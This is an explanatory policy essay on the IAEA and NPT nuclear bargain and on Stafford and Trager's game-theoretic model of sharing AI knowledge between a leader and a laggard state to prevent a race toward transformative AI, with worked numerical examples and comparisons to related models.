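# The IAEA model for AI: sharing civilian knowledge to prevent dangerous technology races

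## What the nuclear bargain trades and who polices it

The nuclear non-proliferation regime is the set of treaties, agencies and supplier agreements through which governments try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It is usually described as an exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and let international inspectors check that they comply. In return, states with nuclear technology promise to help them use it for electricity, medicine, farming and research. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, provides the inspectors and part of the help. Several authors and officials have proposed a similar exchange for artificial intelligence, in which those ahead would share some technology with those behind, who would agree not to pursue the most dangerous kind.

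The nuclear bargain took about fifteen years to put together, and its parts came in an odd order. The offer of help came first, inspectors followed some years later, and the general promise to forgo nuclear weapons came last.

### Help first, control later

In 1945 Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States declared that they favoured spreading nuclear technology for peaceful purposes but would withhold certain knowledge until appropriate safeguards existed. Davenport (2022), in *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA, dates the idea of safeguards to that statement. Talks at the United Nations in the late 1940s raised hard questions about how safeguards would work but did not lead to an agency.

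President Dwight Eisenhower reopened the matter on 8 December 1953 with his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly. He proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each give fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) to a new agency, and that other states draw on this stockpile for civil uses. The speech did not mention safeguards. Davenport explains that Eisenhower's arms-control purpose was instead to reduce the fissile material the Soviet Union could put into bombs.

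The United States dropped the stockpile during the negotiations that followed, but the plan still involved sharing, and negotiators worried that a recipient would move material from a civil programme to a military one. They therefore gave the agency a safeguards role, though they struggled to explain how it would work, and developing countries suspected it was a way to keep the technology from them. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it was founded and carried out its first inspection in 1962. Under Atoms for Peace and related programmes, the United States eventually exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, to 30 countries, mostly as fuel for research reactors.

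The IAEA Statute, which governments approved in October 1956, sets out two aims for the agency in a single article (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose. Davenport, following Roehrlich, describes these aims as a carrot and stick, in which access to the technology was offered in return for control over its use.

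The Statute has the agency safeguard only what it supplies or arranges, plus whatever states ask it to cover. A state that wants help with a project must pledge that the assistance will serve no military purpose and accept inspectors for that project. It does not have to renounce nuclear weapons, and the Statute forbids the agency to add political or military conditions that conflict with the Statute's terms. India, Israel and Pakistan, which are all generally counted as nuclear-armed, have been members since 1957.

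### What the treaty requires of whom

The general renunciation came with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It has two classes of party. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Everyone else joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. The duties that matter here stand in the first four articles of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the text that the UN's disarmament office publishes:

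- Article I binds the nuclear-weapon states. They may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone at all, and may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them.
- Article II binds the non-nuclear-weapon states. They may not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.
- Article III obliges the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. It also obliges every party, as a supplier, to sell nuclear material and specially designed equipment to these states only where safeguards will cover the material.
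- Article IV confirms the right of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, so long as they respect Articles I and II. All parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to do so must help develop peaceful uses further, with the needs of developing areas in mind.

The duty to accept safeguards is firmer than the duty to share civilian technology. The first has a defined scope, and the IAEA verifies compliance. A state must open talks on a safeguards agreement by a fixed date and bring the agreement into force within eighteen months of that. Article IV, which covers sharing, sets no quantities or dates, and no one is responsible for checking whether suppliers comply.

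Non-nuclear-weapon states were also supposed to get more than civil help. Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a safeguards textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory, cites a 2010 American statement that calls disarmament an important part of the bargain. Some states also wanted a promise that nobody would attack them with nuclear weapons. The treaty contains no such promise, although the nuclear-weapon states have since made them separately, with various exceptions. Any estimate of what civil help achieved has to separate its effect from that of these other inducements, and account for the many states that would not have built a bomb anyway.

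A party to the treaty can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Only North Korea has tried. It gave notice in 1993, suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect, and in 2003 lifted the suspension and declared its withdrawal effective the next day. The treaty has no clause on what a departing state owes for the help it received. Rosenthal and colleagues report that in 2010 the five nuclear-weapon states said they would welcome a discussion of what should happen to equipment and materials the state had acquired as a member. Even if a state returned the equipment, its engineers would keep their training.

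### Why the civil and military paths run together

Nuclear technology is dual-use, serving both civilian and military purposes, because of the fuel cycle. Miners dig up uranium ore, which a mill concentrates into a powder called yellowcake. Only about 0.7 per cent of this uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element) that splits readily enough to run most reactors. A conversion plant turns the powder into a gas. An enrichment plant, nowadays usually using fast-spinning centrifuges, then raises the share of uranium-235, typically to between 3 and 5 per cent for a power reactor. Another plant makes the enriched uranium into fuel. In the reactor, some of the remaining uranium captures neutrons and becomes plutonium. The operator can then store the spent fuel or send it for reprocessing. Chemists there dissolve the fuel and separate out the plutonium, in principle for use in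 fresh fuel.

Enrichment and reprocessing are the steps that yield material for a bomb, and specialists call them sensitive nuclear technology. Most of the effort of enriching uranium to weapon grade goes into reaching the level used in reactors. In natural uranium, roughly one atom in 140 is uranium-235. In ordinary reactor fuel, at 4 per cent, it is one in 25. A plant that makes this fuel has therefore removed about 115 of the 139 unwanted atoms that came with each uranium-235 atom, and has only the last 24 or so to deal with to reach 90 per cent. The effort is not strictly proportional to the atoms removed, but it is also concentrated in the early stages. The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapon-grade uranium.

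Reprocessing is dangerous for a different reason. It separates plutonium from the waste in spent fuel, which is so radioactive that nobody can handle it without heavy shielding and remote equipment. A country with a power reactor but no reprocessing plant has plutonium that it cannot readily use in a weapon.

### What suppliers share and what they hold back

Most of what states share is not closely related to these two steps. The Statute lists scientific information, materials, equipment, safety standards, and the training and exchange of scientists. Much of the agency's help involves radioisotopes, the radioactive materials that hospitals use to treat cancer and that researchers use in farming. For example, the agency paid for part of the equipment at Azerbaijan's National Center of Oncology. The IAEA runs this work as technical cooperation. Research reactors are more sensitive, since people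 learn to handle irradiated material by working with them, and many of the older ones used highly enriched uranium as fuel. Power reactors are by far the largest item, and buyers mostly get them through contracts with foreign governments and companies.

At a minimum, Article III of the NPT bars suppliers from selling without safeguards. It leaves open which equipment counts as specially designed, and soon after the treaty took effect a group of fifteen states, the Zangger Committee, began working out a shared interpretation. India's 1974 nuclear test exposed the weakness of relying on safeguards alone. In 1975 the main exporters, with US and Soviet agreement, set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose voluntary controls go further and also cover dual-use goods. Its guidelines ask members to be restrained in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to buyers who accept safeguards.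 Suppliers have also moved towards selling only to states that place all their nuclear material under safeguards, a condition the 1990 NPT review conference encouraged.

The treaty does not prohibit any civil technology by name. A non-nuclear-weapon state may build an enrichment plant if it declares the plant and admits inspectors. But suppliers refuse to sell it one, and some developing countries regard that refusal as a breach of Article IV. Their complaint closely resembles the one developing countries made about safeguards in the 1950s.

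### How safeguards work

Safeguards start with accounting for nuclear material. A state under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard kind for non-nuclear-weapon parties to the NPT, declares its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Plant operators keep accounts in which opening stock, plus receipts and production, minus shipments and losses, should equal closing stock. Inspectors audit the books, count items and measure samples. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, or a little over two per site.

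Inspectors cannot account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA works with thresholds. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". It pairs these amounts with conversion times, which are estimates of how long a state would need to turn each form of material into finished metal parts for a bomb.

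| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds; 1–3 months in spent fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | As for plutonium |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3–12 months |

The right-hand column shows how enrichment and reprocessing cut the time a state needs to make the nuclear parts of a weapon from months to weeks or days. The estimates assume that a cheating state has already built and tested all the other parts. Inspectors have to detect cheating within that time, so they check separated plutonium far more often than low-enriched fuel.

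The quantities are set less cautiously. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading them as the minimum for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Because it is already short of money, member states treat the number as a political matter. The threshold therefore seems to partly reflect what governments will pay for.

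Suppose a state wants plutonium from the storage pond of a large power reactor. A fuel assembly, the bundle of rods that a crane moves as one piece, holds roughly half a tonne of fuel, and after use about 1 per cent of that is plutonium. Two assemblies therefore contain around one significant quantity. The operator lifts two out and replaces them with dummies, a concealment method listed in the glossary. An inspector who counts the assemblies will still get the right number. The inspector must be able to notice within one to three months that two objects under several metres of water, among perhaps hundreds, are not spent fuel. Inspectors therefore use instruments to confirm that spent fuel is present and cameras to detect unexplained movements.

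Plants that handle loose material are harder to check. If a reprocessing plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure its stock to within 1 per cent, the margin of error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Accounting cannot show whether a significant quantity is missing, so inspectors have to rely on surveillance and on close knowledge of how the plant runs.

The safeguards described so far apply to material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had been running a weapons programme at undeclared sites. The IAEA responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which supplements a state's safeguards agreement. Under the protocol, a state reports more, including uranium mines and related research, and inspectors may visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples to look for traces of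 undeclared work. The protocol is meant to establish whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. States may refuse it. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol.

The agency will consider its strongest finding, that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only where both are in force. It has reached that finding for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement on the 2025 safeguards results published by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. For most of the rest, it confirms only that the material the state has declared remains in peaceful use. Other gaps are deliberate. The five nuclear-weapon states open only the facilities they choose to offer. A non-nuclear-weapon state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use other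 than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, if it first makes an arrangement with the agency. States with very little nuclear material may sign a lighter agreement. At the end of 2024, fifteen of them still used an old version that the IAEA's board had judged a weakness in 2005, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency draws no conclusions about those fifteen.

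Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who passes them to the Board of Governors. The Statute reserves some of the Board's 35 seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and recommend that the General Conference of all members suspend the state. These penalties all withdraw help, so they affect only a state that still wants it. Sanctions are a matter for the Security Council, where the five nuclear-weapon states each hold a veto. Davenport counts the lack of enforcement powers and the slowness of referral among the gaps that Iran and others exploited.

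### An agency, a treaty and a trade

People who call for "an IAEA for AI" often conflate three legally and practically separate arrangements. The IAEA is an organisation with staff, laboratories and inspectors. The NPT is a treaty with no staff of its own, and it, not the IAEA Statute, contains the promise not to build weapons. Direct supply is the trade between governments, or between governments and companies, that provides most reactors and fuel. The supplier sets the terms within the limits of Article III of the NPT and the suppliers' guidelines.

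The IAEA and the NPT have different memberships. The IAEA had 180 members on 15 November 2024, according to its *List of Member States*. The Maldives joined in December 2025 and Timor-Leste in September 2026, bringing the total to 182. The NPT has about 190 parties. Timor-Leste brought a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol into force in 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, so it was open to inspection for about two years before it joined the IAEA. North Korea left the agency in 1994 while it was still a party to the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan belong to the agency but have never joined the treaty, and they accept safeguards only on particular items.

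Evidence about one of these arrangements is therefore weak evidence about the others. If reactor sales helped some country towards a bomb, that would not show that the IAEA's cancer programmes did, and a well-run training programme does not prove that anybody gave up a weapon to get it. All three assume that sharing one kind of knowledge restrains the pursuit of another. Nobody had tested this when Eisenhower spoke in 1953, and any version for AI would rest on the same assumption.

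## A formal model of sharing knowledge to stop a race

Sharing technology strengthens the side that is behind, so it is not obvious why the side ahead would keep sharing, or why the side behind would keep its promise once it had what it wanted. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) used game theory to look for conditions under which both sides would keep the bargain because breaking it would leave them worse off. Rival great powers need this kind of self-enforcing agreement because they have no authority above them to enforce it.

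*The IAEA Solution* is a draft dated July 2022, marked as preliminary and not to be cited without permission. No later version seems to have appeared. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Stafford was a research scholar, lists the paper with an abstract but no journal. Trager's publication list at CERIS, a Belgian institute for international studies, gives only the year, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) still cites the 2022 text. The posted file doesn't include the online appendices, which contain the proofs and numerical methods. Readers therefore can't check some of the general results, but they can check the numerical example using the payoffs in the main text.

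### The game

In the model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI in whole units. The state that is ahead is the leader and the other is the laggard. The gap between them at the start is G. In each period, each state decides whether to do research. Doing so lowers a state's payoff by 1 and gives it a chance ν of one discovery. The other payoffs are scaled relative to that 1. The chance of a discovery is the same for both states, however far apart they are.

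The two states are racing towards transformative AI (TAI), Stafford and Trager's term for a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how many units of knowledge it needs to reach TAI. Whenever a state moves beyond what anyone knew before, it has a chance θ of discovering TAI, which ends the race. A laggard that is rediscovering what the leader already knows cannot discover TAI, because the leader has passed that point without finding it.

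Each period of research also carries a chance φ of a failure, in which case both states lose λ, whichever of them caused it. Stafford and Trager have in mind new systems that do harm when first deployed. One of their examples is the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms set off a wave of selling that briefly wiped out over a trillion dollars of wealth.

At the end of each period, the state that knows more may give the other any number of units of knowledge, up to the whole difference. A transfer could mean training foreign scientists or just not restricting exports. It can include how to operate a technology safely and how to regulate it, as well as its designs.

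Knowledge yields a payoff in every period, including after the race has ended. A unit of knowledge gives a state α per period if only that state has it, and α/2 if both do. The first state to reach TAI also receives τ in every later period, while the other loses κ. Both states value a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now. If δ is 0.95, a payoff of 1 per period starting today has a present value of 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

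| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| G | Gap between leader and laggard, in units of knowledge | 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| ν | Chance that a period of research brings a discovery | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is TAI | 0.1 |
| λφ | Expected loss to each state from one state's research, per period | 0.25 |
| α | Value per period of a unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
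| τ | Prize per period for reaching TAI first | 1 |
| κ | Cost per period of losing the race | 4 |
| δ | Discount factor | 0.95 |

### The bargain inside the game

If neither state reacts to what the other did earlier, the usual result is a race, and it can take two forms. In a Perpetual Race both do research until one of them finds TAI. In a Limited Race a state that falls far enough behind gives up for good. (If research is a poor enough investment, there is also an outcome in which neither state ever starts.)

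States that do react to each other's past conduct may be able to avoid the race by sharing knowledge. The leader does all the research and the laggard does none. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. When the leader finds TAI, it keeps that last discovery to itself. If the leader fails to hand over a unit that is due, or the laggard does any research, both race for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this kind of permanent punishment a grim trigger.

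Suppose the leader has 12 units and the laggard has 10. With the values in the table, the laggard earns 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 per period. The leader earns the same 4.5 plus 0.9 for each of the two units that only it has, which makes 6.3. The leader then discovers a thirteenth unit, which turns out not to be TAI, and hands over the eleventh. The laggard's income rises to 4.95 and the leader's to 6.75. If the leader had kept the eleventh unit, it would be earning 7.2.

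A shared unit is therefore worth 0.45 a period to the laggard, or 0.45/(1 − 0.95) = 9 in present value, and the leader loses the same amount. The leader is still better off than before its discovery, but in every such period it could temporarily do even better by refusing to share.

The leader keeps sharing because, under the bargain, it is certain to reach TAI first and suffers fewer failures than it would in a race. Each state expects to lose 0.25 a period to failures when one state does research, and 0.5 when both do. The laggard gives up any chance of winning in exchange for a growing stock of knowledge, which it gets without paying for research. In the example, the wait for TAI averages 1/(νθ) = 1/(0.4 × 0.1) = 25 periods. On average, the leader makes ten discoveries in that time and hands over a unit of knowledge after nine of them.

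### How the gap decides the outcome

A large gap can make a race less likely, because a laggard with almost no chance of winning should be glad of whatever it is offered, and one even further behind may not bother to compete. Stafford and Trager call this the Hopeless Laggard effect and find that it holds only when basic AI, meaning everything short of TAI, is not too valuable. Their first proposition sets a threshold for α, the value of a unit. If α is at or below the threshold, some gap is large enough that the laggard never does research, but if α is above it, every sufficiently large gap leads to a Perpetual Race.

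This threshold depends on two separate decisions, and both can be worked out by hand from the payoffs. A laggard so far behind that it will certainly lose will still do research for the income. Each period of research costs it 1, plus an expected 0.25 from failures it causes itself. In return, it has a 0.4 chance of gaining a unit worth 9, for an expected value of about 3.4 after discounting for one period's delay. It would stop only if α were below about 0.33.

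The leader must decide whether to keep sharing with this hopeless laggard. If it refuses, then while the race lasts it is on average one exclusive unit further ahead than if it had shared, which is worth α/2 a period. But it also loses λφ a period from the laggard's failures. The extra unit makes no difference once TAI arrives, because a leader that shared would have kept its last discovery too. The leader therefore keeps sharing only if α/2 is no more than λφ. If λφ is 0.25, it keeps sharing only if α is at most 0.5.

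Suppose the gap is very large and the other values are the same as in the example. If α is below 0.33, the laggard drops out and gets nothing. If α is between 0.33 and 0.5, the laggard would race, but the leader gives it knowledge in exchange for not racing, because the laggard's failures would do a lot of damage. If α is above 0.5, the leader would rather accept those failures than share, and both states race.

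The example has α at 0.9, well above both thresholds. Here a smaller gap can help, because a laggard close behind might actually win, and the leader will give something up to prevent that. The laggard must not be so close that it would prefer to take its chances. Stafford and Trager name this the Goldilocks effect, since the gap has to be neither too large nor too small. Their second proposition lists conditions that are jointly sufficient for it:

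- Discoveries come often enough (ν is high).
- The value of basic AI is in a middle range, somewhere above the Hopeless Laggard threshold.
- Any single discovery is unlikely to be TAI (θ is low), so the arrangement can be expected to last.
- The stakes of the race for TAI, τ + κ, are high enough.

The second proposition rests partly on numerical computation rather than a full proof. If basic AI is too valuable, no gap can sustain the agreement, because both states have more to gain from breaking it.

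### The worked example

Stafford and Trager plot how much each state gains or loses by cooperating at each gap. At gap 1 the laggard would break the agreement. At gap 2 both would keep it. From gap 3 onwards the leader would break it. Solving the game from the stated payoffs reproduces this pattern and also shows how large the margins are:

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning an open race | Laggard's gain from keeping the bargain | Leader's gain from keeping the bargain |
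|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | +3.1 |
| 2 | 24% | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| 3 | 17% | +5.8 | −0.5 |

The gains are present values, in units of the cost of one research period. The leader's gain is measured just after a discovery, when it must decide whether to share knowledge. If it refuses, its lead grows by one unit before the race begins, so a leader that refuses at gap 2 has a 17 per cent chance of losing the race that follows.

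At gap 2 the leader prefers the bargain by 0.8, which is less than the cost of one period of research. A modest error in estimating the laggard's position or the value of a unit would be enough to reverse that preference. The example shows that such a bargain can exist, but it gives no reason to think the conditions for one are common.

If the cost of losing the race, κ, falls from 4 to 1 and nothing else changes, the bargain fails at every gap. The laggard would now accept it at any gap, even 1, since it has less to gain from winning. But the leader always refuses, because losing to the laggard is no longer bad enough to justify giving away half the value of each unit. The leader's gain from keeping the bargain is −1.2 at gap 1 and even lower at larger gaps.

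This is why higher stakes can make cooperation possible. A large enough gap will always satisfy the laggard, but the leader will cooperate at that gap only if it fears losing. Higher stakes also make a close laggard less willing to concede, however. If κ rises to 10, then by the same calculation cooperation works at gaps of 3 and 4 but no longer at 2. Two states could therefore lose a stable agreement if both came to believe that TAI mattered more than they had thought.

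"Stakes" here means the difference between winning and losing. The model represents shared danger separately, as λφ, and raising it makes a distant leader more willing to share knowledge. Other assumptions can reverse that result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a near winner-takes-all race in which greater catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions under which rational competitors deploy dangerous systems.

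### When one side cannot see what the other does

The model so far assumes that each state sees everything the other does. Real governments would have to worry about secret research and concealed discoveries. Stafford and Trager examine these two problems in separate extensions and look for equilibria in both by computer.

In the first, the laggard can do research in secret, which is attractive because it has little to lose. If the research goes well, it may reach TAI first, and if it goes badly, the leader is still sending it knowledge, so it never falls further behind than it was at the start. But it cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing the research, so it earns nothing from them until then. Its experiments can also fail, in which case the leader infers that it has been doing research in secret and ends the agreement. If each period of research had a one in ten chance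 of causing a failure, for example, the laggard would have about a 35 per cent chance of getting through ten periods undetected.

For some parameter values, the laggard gains by cheating, so the leader foresees this and never agrees to share. For others, such as when TAI is many periods away or when failures are very likely or very damaging, the laggard does better by keeping the bargain, even without inspection. The model assumes that secret tests are as risky as open deployment. This seems too favourable to the bargain, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that small secret tests might be safer. They reply that even if secret research could never cause a failure, and so could never be discovered, some laggards would still prefer to avoid the expense and take what the leader gives them.

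Hidden work still leaves less room for agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds an effect in the same direction. Restraint between two firms is harder to sustain if capabilities stay hidden for a time before deployment, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

In the second extension, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it can no longer demand a unit for each one. Instead, the leader hands over one unit every K periods, regardless of its own progress. In the example, the leader makes 0.4 discoveries per period, and no whole number K matches that rate exactly. The gap tends to close if the leader shares a unit every two periods, which is faster than it makes discoveries, and tends to grow if it shares one every three periods, which is slower.

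Either way, the gap between the leader and the laggard drifts, and there is always some chance that the agreement will collapse. After a run of bad luck, the leader may reach a due date with nothing to share that the laggard lacks. The laggard cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or withholding discoveries, so the race begins. If sharing is due every three periods, a leader that started two units ahead and discovered nothing for nine periods would have nothing to share at the third due date. With a 0.4 chance of a discovery in each period, the probability of this is about 1 per cent, although the risk builds up over a long agreement. Stafford and Trager still find equilibria of this kind when the chance and the value of a discovery are both in a middle range and few discoveries lead to TAI.

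In each extension, only one state can hide what it is doing. Neither covers the case where both can, which is closer to the position of two rival governments. Stafford and Trager also argue informally that verification may matter less than it seems. A leader that hides a discovery generally cannot sell products based on it, and a laggard that cheats on a large scale has to hire people and buy equipment, which others would notice. They suggest that a little undetected cheating could even help, by drawing in laggards that would otherwise stay out. But they expect that an actual agreement would often need a way to detect large-scale cheating.

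### Why money can fail where knowledge works

Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stay out of the race instead of sharing its technology. A single large payment does not work, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Regular payments avoid that problem but have a different one.

The leader goes on making discoveries while the laggard stands still, so the gap widens. The laggard becomes less of a threat, and the most the leader would give it declines. In conditions that would produce a Limited Race, there is a gap beyond which the laggard would give up anyway. Once the gap is that wide, the leader can stop giving the laggard anything without setting off a race. The laggard expects this, so it does better to break the agreement and start racing just before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that in turn and would stop giving a little earlier,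 which gives the laggard reason to leave earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the beginning, so neither will sign.

Sharing knowledge avoids this because the laggard stays as close to the leader as it was on the first day, however long the agreement lasts. Its threat to resume racing therefore remains as strong as it was at the start, which deters the leader from breaking the agreement.

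Payments fail in this way when discoveries come quickly but TAI is a long way off, because the laggard can then predict fairly accurately when the payments will stop. If discoveries are rare, the leader may keep paying for a very long time even when it is one step from the point where it would stop, so the laggard is content to wait. In some other cases both kinds of agreement work, and in others only payment does. Stafford and Trager see one practical advantage in payment, which is that an unexpected event becomes less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race as the gap grows.

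The bargain lasts because the laggard remains dangerous, and advocates of sharing have to accept that. Governments that restrict exports of advanced technology usually want their rivals to fall further behind. A leader with that aim would not want this bargain, even in cases where, in the model, accepting leaves it better off.

The same reasoning applies if the leader lets the laggard use its technology without explaining how it works, for instance through an online interface. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote but do not analyse it. If using a system teaches the laggard little about building one, giving access is more like giving money than sharing knowledge. The laggard's own stock of knowledge would barely grow, and the leader could cut off access once the gap was wide enough.

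### Two players and a threat

The model has only two players. Stafford and Trager leave larger numbers to future work, and when they apply the model to the nuclear treaty, they treat the states with weapons and the states without them as two groups. If there were three laggards, at gaps 1, 2 and 3 from the same leader, and the worked example applied to each pair, the leader would make a deal only with the middle one. The nearest would still race, so the leader would no longer be certain of reaching TAI first, which was a large part of its reason for making a deal. The middle laggard could also pass on what it received to the third.

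The threat to race permanently after any breach is also questionable. Suppose the laggard in the example is at gap 2 and the leader catches it doing research. After one period of open competition, the gap is still 2 about half the time. Both states would then be better off resuming the bargain than racing, and if they expect to forgive each other, the threat deters much less. Game theorists use this kind of threat, called a grim trigger, because it is the harshest simple punishment and so shows whether any cooperation is possible. Diplomats would need a milder punishment that still deters breaches.

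*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same two simplifications, with two main blocs and a race that restarts after a defection. It measures an agreement's stability by how much the first party to defect could raise its chance of winning. By that measure, a laggard at gap 2 in Stafford and Trager's example has a lot to gain from defecting, since its chance would rise from zero to 24 per cent. It stays in the agreement because the knowledge it receives and the research costs it avoids are worth more to it.

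In the game, the laggard is also as likely as the leader to make a discovery in any period. In a model from RAND, the American research institute, economic feedback can turn a temporary technological lead into a lasting constraint on the rival. If leads work this way, the laggard's threat to resume racing weakens over time even if it keeps receiving knowledge. The leader could then stop sharing for the same reason that it stops paying in the version with money.

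Knowledge is harder to measure in practice than in the game, where every player knows what a unit of knowledge is and can tell whether one has been transferred. Stafford and Trager suggest that real parties might agree to hand over all research up to a certain date, or to disclose particular milestones on a schedule. Either measure would be crude, and the margins in the example are so narrow that a dispute over whether the leader had delivered a full unit could end the agreement.

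### Whether shared knowledge is safe

In the model, knowledge that one state shares with another never causes a failure. Stafford and Trager reason that the leader has already tested it and can pass on what it learned along with the design, so the laggard does not repeat the leader's mistakes. Because of this assumption, the bargain cuts expected failure losses from 0.5 to 0.25 a period.

The assumption is reasonable for accidents that come from not understanding a new design, but harder to defend for misuse, which Stafford and Trager also count among failures. Their example is a commercial drone that terrorists modify to carry explosives. The drone may work perfectly for its first owner, and the danger grows with the number of people who have one. In the worked example, the leader hands over an average of 0.36 units a period. If each unit brought an expected loss of about 0.7 to both states,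 the reduction in failures would disappear.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when states deploy technologies before learning how to make them safe. They find that if the rivalry is only moderate, or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Help that closed the gap could therefore lead a second country to deploy the technology. The sharing bargain keeps the gap constant, which gives some protection, but only if the leader can control how much the laggard learns. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even working together on safety research may, among other risks, advance a rival's capabilities, expose sensitive information and create opportunities for harm.

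The payoffs also count only the two competitors. Stafford and Trager say that for the most dangerous technologies, a total ban might be better for humanity than an agreement to let one state continue. For other technologies, slower discovery could harm third parties more than the reduced risk benefits them.

### One ladder or two branches

The model differs most from the nuclear case in how the shared technology relates to the forbidden one. Nuclear suppliers can help a state with cancer clinics and power reactors while withholding enrichment. In the model, basic AI and TAI lie on a single scale of knowledge, with TAI higher up, so each unit of knowledge the laggard receives brings it one unit closer to TAI.

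In the worked example, when the leader reaches TAI from a gap of 2, the laggard is three rungs below TAI. At 0.4 discoveries a period, the laggard could reach TAI by itself in seven or eight periods, after an agreement that lasted 25 periods on average. This doesn't affect the model's results, because the game ends when the first state reaches TAI. Outside the model, it would matter a great deal unless the winner could prevent others from following. A nuclear equivalent would be a programme that brought every member within a few years of a bomb and relied on the leader to deal with the result.

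The two cases also differ in what the laggard gives up. In the game, it must give up all research. Stafford and Trager note that a real agreement could allow research in related areas if it did not lead too close to the forbidden technology, as the nuclear treaty does. Such an agreement has to separate permitted areas from forbidden ones, but the game places all research on a single ladder and distinguishes it only by how advanced it is.

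Nuclear weapons already existed when governments negotiated the treaty, too. Stafford and Trager treat this as a simpler version of their game, in which the leader makes its breakthrough immediately. That is hard to reconcile with their rules, under which nobody can move after the breakthrough. The leader would have already won the race, so it would have no reason to share. To represent the nuclear bargain, the model would need a second prize that laggards could still win, and some harm to the leader if they did.

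A different model shows how much depends on this point. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a leader and a laggard that each divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. There is some chance of a conflict, in which they would fight over everything that both have produced. Beforehand, the leader may offer its technology and the laggard may accept it, with no promise of restraint in return.

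Sharing dual-use technology makes the laggard better at producing both weapons and goods. A laggard that is far behind puts all its resources into weapons, and at first it uses any improvement to produce more of them, so the leader may refuse to share. A laggard that is closer also produces goods, which increase the total at stake, so the leader may be glad to help it. If conflict is certain, the leader never shares with a laggard whose productivity could reach no more than a third of the leader's.

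A purely civilian technology instead makes producing goods more attractive to the laggard, so the laggard arms less, while the leader arms more. The leader always wants to make this transfer, but the laggard may refuse it, especially when far behind, because it would end up richer but weaker. A knowledge-sharing bargain built on separate branches could therefore fail because the laggard did not want the technology offered, which cannot happen with a distant laggard in Stafford and Trager's game.

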